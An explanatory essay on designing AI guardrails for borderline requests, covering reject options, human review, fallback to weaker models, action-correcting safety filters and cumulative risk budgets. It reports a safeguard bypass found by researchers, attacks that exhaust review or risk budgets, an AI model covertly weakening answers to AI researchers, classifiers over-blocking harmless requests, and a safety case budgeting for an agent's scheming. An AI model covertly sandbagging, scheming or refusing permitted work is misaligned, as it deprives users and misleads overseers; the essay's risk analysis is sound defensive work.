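A guardrail can refer borderline cases to a human reviewer, delay the decision until there is more evidence or provide a restricted service, instead of deciding by a random draw. Each option replaces the single jump between approval and refusal with two jumps, which can both be smaller.

### The reject option

In machine learning, a classifier with a reject option may decline to classify a case and pass it on. The standard method is Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 and passing the case on has a loss of c. For two classes, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a rule under which the classifier answers "positive" if the probability of the positive class is above 1 − c, answers "negative" if it is below c, and otherwise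 passes the case on. With c = 0.2, the classifier answers only when it is more than 80% sure.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that passing a case on must carry a smaller penalty than guessing. With two classes, the better guess is wrong at most half the time, so if an error has a penalty of 1, passing a case on is useless when its penalty, c, is above 0.5.

The classifier only needs to put the probability on the right side of each threshold. With c = 0.2, for example, 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. But *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are significantly wrong and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. A guardrail needs separate thresholds anyway, because a harmful approval does much more damage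 than a needless refusal.

### Deriving the review band

In the running example, with B = 1 and C = 100, suppose a review reduces the payoff by r = 0.2 units, and the reviewer stops every harmful action and no others. The average payoff is then (1 − p)B − r for review, B − pC for acting and 0 for refusing.

Review is better than acting when p is above r/(C − B), or about 0.2%, and better than refusing when p is below 1 − r/B, or 80%. Two cutoffs therefore replace the 1% cutoff, and requests between them go to review. The upper cutoff is so high because a perfect reviewer can pick out the harmless requests even when most are harmful.

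The 10,000 requests have risks spread evenly from 0 to 2%. The guardrail approves about 1,010 of them immediately and sends the other 8,990 (90%) to review. Compared with a hard cutoff at 1%, this raises the total value from 2,500 to about 8,000 units, after subtracting 1,798 units for the reviews, and reduces the expected number of harmful events from 25 to 1. Most of the gain comes from requests with risks above 1%, which the hard cutoff refuses even though at least 98% of them are harmless.

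The jumps in expected harm are also smaller. Getting a request approved instead of refused at the 1% cutoff adds 1 unit of expected harm, while getting one approved instead of reviewed at 0.2% adds only 0.2 units. If every estimate is 0.02 percentage points too low, about 100 requests are still wrongly approved without review, but they cause about 0.2 harmful events instead of 1. A request with a 1.01% risk would be approved without review only if its estimate were about 0.81 points too low, whereas an error of just over 0.01 points was enough under the hard cutoff.

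### When reviewers are scarce

Few operators have enough reviewers to check 90% of requests, so most should reserve review for the requests where it adds the most value. A perfect review adds 99p − r below 1%, where the guardrail would otherwise approve the request, and 1 − p − r above 1%, where it would otherwise refuse. The gain is largest at 1% and falls steeply below it but only slowly above it, so scarce reviews should go mainly to requests that the guardrail would otherwise refuse.

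The operator can find the best band by raising r in the formulas until the band contains as many requests as there are reviews available. The final r reflects the limited supply of reviews as well as the 0.2 units that each one still takes to carry out.

| Reviews available | Risks sent to review | Effective price | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.990 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.998% to 1.198% | 0.988 | 3,289 |
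| 5,000 | 0.99% to 1.99% | 0.980 | 6,425 |
| 7,000 | 0.60% to 2% | 0.594 | 7,609 |
| 8,990 or more | 0.20% to 2% | 0.200 | 8,001 |

The effective price also measures the jump at the edges of the band. With only 1,000 reviews, steering a request from review to approval adds almost 1 unit of expected harm, nearly as much as with no reviewers.

An attacker can use up the reviewers' time by sending thousands of borderline requests. The operator therefore has to decide in advance what happens to requests no one has time to review. Approving them would reward the attacker, and refusing them would hurt other customers. Giving each customer a limited number of reviews reduces the problem.

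### Reviewers who make mistakes

Suppose a reviewer catches a share s of harmful actions and wrongly stops a share f of harmless ones. Review then beats acting when p is above

(r + fB) / (s(C − B) + fB),

and beats refusing when p is below

((1 − f)B − r) / ((1 − f)B + (1 − s)(C − B)).

With f = 5%, the review band shrinks quickly as the reviewer misses more:

| Harmful actions caught | Review band |
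|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25% to 79% |
| 90% | 0.28% to 6.9% |
| 50% | 0.50% to 1.5% |
| 25% | none |

A reviewer who misses one harmful action in ten is still useful for requests near the cutoff, but it is better to refuse requests with a 20% risk without review.

Fatigue could lower the share of harmful requests that reviewers catch. With perfect review, only about 99 of the 8,990 reviewed requests are harmful, so someone who approved everything unread would be right 99% of the time. Suppose reviewers who catch 90% would catch only 50% if they had to handle all of the roughly 8,600 requests in the band set for a 90% catch rate. The total value would then fall from about 6,590 units to 2,710, hardly better than having no reviewers. If sending them only the 4,000 most valuable cases kept them at 90%, the total would be about 4,910. An operator can check for fatigue by mixing in known harmful test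 requests and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### What a second look can settle

Laboratories use a second measurement in much the same way. ISO 10576, *Statistical methods — Guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* (2022), recommends a two-stage procedure in which a borderline first result leads to a second measurement. This makes an item just inside the limit more likely to pass. It also makes an item just outside slightly more likely to pass, and the standard offers a one-stage procedure for cases where that is unacceptable.

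In a simplified example, repeating borderline measurements passes more items that are well inside the limit, but also more items that are exactly at it. Suppose a laboratory passes an item that measures at least two standard uncertainties below an upper limit. If the first reading is less than two standard uncertainties from the limit, on either side, the laboratory measures again and averages the two readings. The average has a smaller uncertainty, so it only needs to be 1.4 times the original standard uncertainty below the limit. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, an item that is truly two standard uncertainties inside the limit passes about 82% of the time, up from 50% with one reading. An item exactly at the limit passes about 3.8% of the time, up from 2.3%.

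Running the same predictor twice doesn't catch a mistake it makes both times. A guardrail's second stage needs a different source of error, so it should use, for example, a separately trained predictor or a person with access to other records.

More computation or a second estimate can bring q closer to p, but that doesn't help if p is at the cutoff. In that case, only new evidence can change the answer, and its value depends on how far it moves p.

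For example, a guardrail might ask a customer what a request is for. Suppose 80% of customers give answers that lower the risk from 1% to 0.25%, and the other 20% give answers that raise it to 4%. Approving only the first group yields an average of 0.6 units per request, compared with 0 for approving or refusing everyone, so the question is worth asking if its drawbacks amount to less than that. If the answers only moved the risk to 0.9% or 1.1%, with equal probability, the question would be worth 0.05 units.

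Review is of little use when no evidence available in time can separate the harmful cases from the harmless ones. If a 1% risk comes from weather that nobody can forecast, for example, a reviewer can only confirm the 1%. Review is more likely to help when a range of probabilities spans the cutoff because someone has yet to check a fact.

### Falling back to a weaker model

A restricted service doesn't need a reviewer. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse. According to Anthropic, the classifiers looked for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When they flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user was told.

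In the running example, suppose the weaker model's answer is worth 0.7 units and carries a tenth of the risk. Falling back to that model is then the best choice when the risk is between 0.33% and 7%. Below that range the full answer is better, and above it refusing is better. The total value is 6,250 units, and the expected number of harmful events is 12.5, half as many as with a hard cutoff. But if the weaker model carried 70% of the risk, falling back would never be the best choice.

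At launch, fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes justified fallbacks, so it isn't a false-positive rate. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a "safety margin", and that this band was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. After Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

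The margin was widest in biology, where Fable 5 blocked almost all queries at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing, mainly by allowing everyday health and educational questions. If the tests were typical of real use, most of the original biology fallbacks involved requests that Anthropic later decided Fable could answer. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

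Later versions reduced fallbacks further. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users of Fable 5.1, released in September, could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Axios also gave a figure of 85% for biology, but this probably repeats the August improvement, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic chose a wider cybersecurity margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking, but still reduced false positives from their level at Fable 5's launch.

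Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with a drop of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the classifiers got better at telling requests apart, rather than just having their cutoff moved. The figures don't include the share of harmless requests that the classifiers still flag.

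Restricted service can leave users with weaker answers even on harmless tasks. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, than the less restricted Mythos 5.1, which has identical weights. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards triggered by unrelated tasks. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model, so designers also have to test how well that model resists misuse.

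Fallbacks also make a system harder to evaluate. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully test Fable 5, because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

Users can work around a fallback only if they know about it. At first, Fable 5 deliberately gave weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, Anthropic said it would make these safeguards visible and admitted, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

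Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current rules. After a fallback, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Users can instead choose to have the conversation pause so that they can edit the request. The classifiers check files and search results as well as what the user types, so text on someone else's web page can trigger a fallback.

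Anthropic also runs verification programmes that give approved organizations access to models with fewer restrictions. Vetting a customer once can cost much less than reviewing every request. If vetting costs 50 units and the customer sends 1,000 requests, that is 0.05 units per request, a quarter of what a review costs in the example. But a mistake in vetting affects all 1,000 requests.

### Correcting the action

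When an AI agent is in the middle of a task, a guardrail may be able to replace a dangerous action with a safer one. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) adapts the safety filter, a method from control engineering. Like the Simplex architecture, the filter pairs a monitor, which predicts whether an action will lead to trouble, with a fallback policy that chooses safer actions.

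The designer defines a margin function, which measures how far the current situation is from failure. For a shopping agent, this could be the user's bank balance minus their monthly living costs. The monitor then estimates the smallest margin that will occur if the agent takes the proposed action and the fallback policy keeps the margin as large as it can from then on. If this estimate is positive, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the fallback policy chooses another action.

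Suppose a user has $500 more than their living costs, the agent wants to spend $300, and an unavoidable bill of $250 is due next week. The purchase looks safe today because it leaves $200, but the smallest future margin is −$50. The filter would block the purchase and might choose a cheaper product. If it acted only once the balance was too low, it would have no good options.

Pandya and colleagues trained the monitor and the fallback policy by trial and error (reinforcement learning) on simulated outcomes. They tested both in simulations of self-driving, online shopping and driver assistance. The monitors were more accurate than guardrails trained on text labels, and correcting an action balanced safety and task performance better than blocking it.

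This kind of filter still has a sharp threshold, at a predicted margin of zero. If a small error triggers an unnecessary correction, the agent loses some efficiency but can often still finish the task. The filter may also be able to recover at the next step after an error lets a slightly unsafe action through, but only if a safe course of action remains. The method also depends on a simulation that includes the relevant harms and a margin function that measures them, so a shopping filter that tracks only the bank balance won't stop the agent from revealing the user's address.

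### When waiting is harmful

Pandya and colleagues give the example of an AI system that refuses to steer a car approaching an obstacle at high speed. The refusal can cause an accident. Sending the decision to a human reviewer would not help, because the car would hit the obstacle before the reviewer could answer.

In less urgent cases, delay reduces the value of a review. If a three-hour queue cuts the benefit of a request from 1 to 0.7, perfect review beats immediate approval only above a risk of about 0.5%, instead of 0.2%. If waiting can also cause harm, even a small chance of that harm can cancel the advantage of review. At a risk of 1%, a perfect review is worth 0.79 units more than immediate approval, so a 0.79% chance that the delay causes a harm of 100 units would make the two equal.

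A designer has to choose the response to a borderline case according to what could happen while the case waits for review. A request to publish a laboratory protocol can usually wait a day. A warning about a dangerous drug interaction may not be able to wait, and an immediate answer from a weaker model could be safer than a better answer the next day. A moving vehicle needs a fallback action, such as braking, that the system can begin without waiting for approval.

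## Many decisions under one limit on total risk

A cutoff limits the risk of each approval but not the number of approvals. In the running example, the 5,000 approvals under a 1% cutoff are expected to result in 25 harmful events, although no single approval breaks the rule. If harms are independent, about 140 approvals of average risk are enough to bring the chance of at least one harm to 50%.

A margin lowers the total risk but doesn't limit it. With a margin of 0.2 percentage points, the guardrail approves 4,000 requests and the expected number of harms is 16, but if twice as many requests arrive, the expected number rises to 32. Smoothing doesn't help either, because a distortion that affects every estimate still adds about as many approvals as it would under a hard cutoff. Limiting the total requires a rule that tracks the running total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*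 (2026) describes combining separate risks into one judgement about a whole system as underdeveloped for the most advanced AI.

### One limit per answer and one for the deployment

The Scientist AI design sets a guardrail threshold, α, for each answer and a second threshold, A_safe, for the whole deployment. A_safe is the largest acceptable rise in the log-odds of harm compared with a system that withholds every answer.

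Suppose a harm has a 0.1% chance of happening if the system answers nothing, and A_safe is 2.31, which allows that chance to rise to 1%. An answer that adds 0.01 to the log-odds raises the chance only from 0.1% to 0.101%, and few designers would block it. But if the increases simply add up, 231 such answers use the whole allowance, and 1,000 raise the chance of harm to about 96%. To keep 1,000 answers within the allowance, α would have to be about 0.0023.

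The increases may not add up to the total risk. The guardrail compares releasing an answer with withholding it while the rules for all other answers stay the same. Suppose either of two answers would be enough to enable an attack, and the guardrail evaluates each as if the other will be released anyway. Withholding either one then changes nothing, so the guardrail calculates an increase of zero for each and releases both. If the attack needs both answers, the guardrail instead counts the same danger twice.

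Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable releases could combine into a larger effect, and write that a real deployment "must additionally establish" how the increases for single answers relate to the total. For a deployment of limited length, they suggest a fixed threshold per release or a risk budget that the system updates as it runs, but leave the details to future work. Until someone works out that relation, compliance with A_safe is an assumption, even for a predictor that reports the posterior exactly.

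### How many errors a dangerous predictor needs

A separate part of their argument concerns predictors that aren't exact. They call a predictor dangerous if its deployment behind the guardrail would exceed A_safe. Their theorem states that the probability of training such a predictor is at most the product of two numbers:

- the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with a similar loss
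- the largest factor by which training can increase that share.

If the share were 10^−12 and the factor 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. In practice, nobody can calculate either number directly, so the case for safety depends on reasons to think both are small.

The share is likely to be small because the harms in question require many underestimates, or very large ones. The illustrative figure of 10^−20,000 for the 10,000 errors in the chatbot example assumes that the errors are independent, and without that assumption there is no figure for the share.

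The result depends almost entirely on errors being independent across turns. Suppose all 10,000 chatbot turns lie exactly at the cutoff, so a predictor approves a turn if it underestimates the risk even slightly, and half of all predictors do so on any given turn. With independent errors, the share of predictors that approve every turn is only about 10^−3,010. If each predictor makes the same error on every turn, half of them approve all 10,000.

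The table adds a margin to this example, assuming that errors are normally distributed across predictors with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points.

| Margin | Share approving one turn | Share approving all 10,000, independent errors | Share approving all 10,000, one shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10^−3,010 | 50% |
| 0.1 points | 16% | about 10^−8,000 | 16% |
| 0.2 points | 2.3% | about 10^−16,400 | 2.3% |
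| 0.3 points | 0.13% | about 10^−28,700 | 0.13% |

When the errors have a common cause, having many turns doesn't protect against exceeding the limit. The margin still does, because the shared error would have to be larger than the margin to exceed the limit. The percentages assume a normal distribution, which a hidden tendency may not follow.

Bengio and colleagues mention one possible common cause of errors, which is that a predictor could give too much weight to the explanation that a hidden malicious agent is behind the data. That one mistake could shift many answers together. They argue that training gives no signal towards such predictors, so it could only find them by accident. This is a reason to expect the theorem's second factor to be small, but it doesn't establish how common these predictors are to begin with.

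Their appendix gives a more careful version of the rarity argument, in which errors can point in many independent directions. Suppose 10,000 of a million directions matter for a harm. If errors are spread evenly, an average predictor has 1% of its total squared error in those harmful directions. By their formula, the fraction of predictors with 2% or more there is at most about 10^−850. But if 1% or less is enough to cause the harm, the formula gives no bound.

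Bengio and colleagues also warn that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training loss. Tiny shifts across a cutoff seem to be such errors, which is another reason to use a margin.

To test the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, they propose training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with nearly the same loss. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Even if the claim holds, the 25 expected harms in the running example remain, because a single approval is enough to cause a harm.

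### A budget for expected harm

An operator can limit total risk directly with a risk budget. Each approval uses up part of the budget equal to its estimated risk, and approvals stop when the budget runs out.

Suppose the operator allows 10 expected harms instead of 25 and approves the safest requests first. There are 500,000 requests per unit of probability, so a cutoff of c approves 500,000 × c requests with an average risk of c/2. The expected number of harms is therefore 250,000 × c². Setting this equal to 10 gives a cutoff of about 0.63%, which approves 3,162 requests. Their total value is 2,162 units, so the lower limit cuts expected harm by 60% and value by 14%. Lowering the limit has the same effect as raising the assumed loss from a harmful event from 100 units to 158.

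To approve the safest requests first, an operator has to know what other requests will arrive. An operator who keeps the 1% cutoff and approves requests in order of arrival uses up the budget after about 4,000 requests and has to refuse the remaining 6,000. With a good forecast of the mix, the operator can avoid this by setting the cutoff at 0.63% from the start. The operator can also divide the budget in advance, which gives each of the 10,000 requests an allowance of 0.1%.

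| Rule | Approvals | Expected harms | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% cutoff, no budget | 5,000 | 25 | 2,500 |
| Budget of 10, safest first | 3,162 | 10 | 2,162 |
| Budget of 10, in order of arrival | about 2,000 | 10 | about 1,000 |
| Budget of 10, divided equally | 500 | 0.25 | 475 |

The equal division leaves almost all of the budget unused, because most requests are too risky for their allowance and the others need less than they get. Control engineers have the same problem. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) describes a simulated system that must stay within two boundaries, with at most a 3% probability of any failure. Dividing the 3% equally left the true probability of failure far below the limit. Repeatedly moving unused allowance to where it was needed brought that probability close to 3%.

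Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitoring system that divides a risk budget among an AI system's data, hardware and model. In one result, they divide an allowed probability of failure equally over components and time steps, then subtract a margin for calibration error from each step's limit. With a total of 1%, three components and 1,000 steps, each limit is about 0.00033% before the subtraction, so a larger calibration error would leave no allowance.

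### What happens when the estimates are wrong

If every estimate is 0.02 percentage points too low, the operator with a budget of 10 approves 100 more requests, and the true expected number of harms is about 10.6. In general, the true total can exceed the budget by at most the number of approvals times the largest underestimate, however many requests lie near the cutoff. An excess of 0.6 would take about a hundred such periods to detect, because the actual number of harms has a standard deviation of about 3 if harms are independent.

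If every estimate is 0.2 points too low, the true total risk is about 17 units, against a budget of 10. The operator can guard against such errors by adding a margin to the risk charged for each approval. As with a single decision, the true total then stays within the budget as long as no estimate is too low by more than the margin. A margin of 0.02 points lowers the number of approvals to 3,064 and, if the estimates are accurate, the total value to 2,125. A margin of 0.2 points lowers them to 2,317 and 1,780, because the margins alone use 4.6 of the 10 units.

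The budget does little to stop someone from manipulating a few cases. If ten requests serve one purpose and each has a risk of 0.64%, lowering their estimates by 0.01 percentage points gets all ten approved, though this adds only 0.06 expected harms. Larger distortions do more damage, since ten requests with a 50% risk that pass with estimates of 0.1% add 5 expected harms but count as only 0.01 against the budget. An attacker could also deliberately exhaust the budget with about 1,670 requests at a 0.6% risk, so that the guardrail refuses everyone else.

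The expected number of harms is the sum of the individual risks whether or not the harms are independent, but the actual number can vary far more if they aren't. If 10 harms are expected, and they are independent and individually unlikely, the chance of more than 20 is about 0.16%. Suppose instead that the 3,162 approvals each have a 0.316% risk because of one possible flaw they share, which would make them all harmful. The expected number is still 10, but there is now a 0.316% chance of 3,162 harms at once. An operator who can't tolerate that outcome needs a separate limit on the number of actions that could fail together.

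For catastrophes, the operator may want to limit the probability of any harm happening. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) does this with Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities, however the failures depend on each other. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) examines how much the sum overestimates the true probability. The sum is exact when no two failures can happen together, and the overestimate is largest when they all coincide. For planning a path around obstacles, where a collision at one moment doesn't usually imply others, a sum of 1% corresponds to a true probability of about 0.99%.

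### When every stage adds its own margin

The risk estimates behind a budget are often built in stages. One team might estimate the chance that a user has bad intentions, and others the chances that the answer helps that user, that the user acts on it, that other safeguards fail and that the result is serious. These five chances are then multiplied together. If each team doubles its figure to be safe, the final estimate is 32 times too high, and a request with a true risk of 0.1% appears to have a risk of 3.2%. With a 1% cutoff, only 156 of the 10,000 requests pass, for a total value of 154 units instead of 2,500.

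The alternative is to carry the uncertainty through the calculation and add one margin at the end. Suppose each team is 95% sure the true value is at most twice its central estimate, the five errors are independent, and their logarithms follow a normal distribution. The 95% upper bound for the product is then 2^√5, or about 4.7, times the central estimate. Dividing the cutoff by 4.7 lets 1,061 requests pass, worth 949 units. The factor of 32 gives about 99.99% protection, which none of the teams chose. But if the five errors have a common cause, they can all reach their upper bounds together, and the 95% bound is then 32 times the central estimate.

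*Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (Safety Case Forum, 2015), a guide by UK nuclear operators, warns that analysts may not notice when several pessimistic inputs combine to make a result unrealistic. It gives the example of calculating the radiation dose from an airborne release. If three of the inputs are each ten times worse than the best estimate, the calculated dose is a thousand times higher.

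Excessive caution can also cause harm. The operators note that it can lead to extra inspections, which expose maintenance workers to radiation, or delay the removal of a hazard. They think caution matters most near a "cliff edge", where a slightly worse input leads to a different kind of accident. This can happen with a liquid radioactive enough to heat itself significantly.

According to D'Auria's *IAEA SSG-2 Deterministic Safety Analysis for NPP* (2010), analysts first used cautious models with cautious inputs because computers were limited and data were scarce. As experiments and models improved, many countries moved towards realistic calculations with a separate evaluation of uncertainty, an approach called best estimate plus uncertainty. In one version, analysts run a realistic model many times with randomly drawn inputs and compare a high result with the safety limit. With 59 runs,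 there is a 95% chance that the highest result is above the 95th percentile. The International Atomic Energy Agency's current guide, *SSG-2 (Rev. 1) Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers conservative, realistic and combined approaches.

A guardrail designer could do the same, but would need a credible distribution for each input and for how the inputs vary together. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, find that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. They also find that all five of the other industries they examined, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. A better calculation of total risk therefore may not remove the need for some absolute prohibitions.

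### Dividing the total in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes a draft safety case for a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write some of the software for robots that work alongside people. The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm includes any death or a loss of more than $10 million.

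| Cause of harm | Allowance |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| Mistakes | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |
| Total | 1 in 10,000 |

Scheming here means covertly pursuing an aim that conflicts with the company's intentions. Barrett and colleagues assign each harm scenario to exactly one branch so that the allowances add up. A scenario with several causes goes to the branch of its dominant cause, though they haven't yet tested this rule on such scenarios. By Boole's inequality, counting a scenario twice would only make the total more cautious, but leaving one out could make it too low.

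The draft also divides scheming into harm through the robots' software and harm through the company's own systems. It doesn't yet set allowances for the two, but its claim for the software branch is 1 in 40,000, which is the entire allowance for scheming. Any risk from the other branch could therefore push the total over the limit. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived the overall target of 1 in 10,000. They present the case as a basis for deciding whether to fund more work, and much of the evidence has yet to be gathered.

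The draft relies partly on several automated tools to catch harmful code, and these too can fail from a common cause. If three tools each miss 10% of harmful changes and their errors are independent, all three will miss 0.1% of the changes. If they all miss the same changes, that figure rises to 10%. Barrett and colleagues point out that tools may share blind spots if the agent helped to build them. They therefore exclude such tools when counting how many different checks the company has.

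The limit also covers only one company for three months. If 1,000 companies each used an agent with exactly that level of risk, the expected number of unacceptable harms would be 0.4 a year. If they all used the same underlying model, one flaw could cause many such harms at once.
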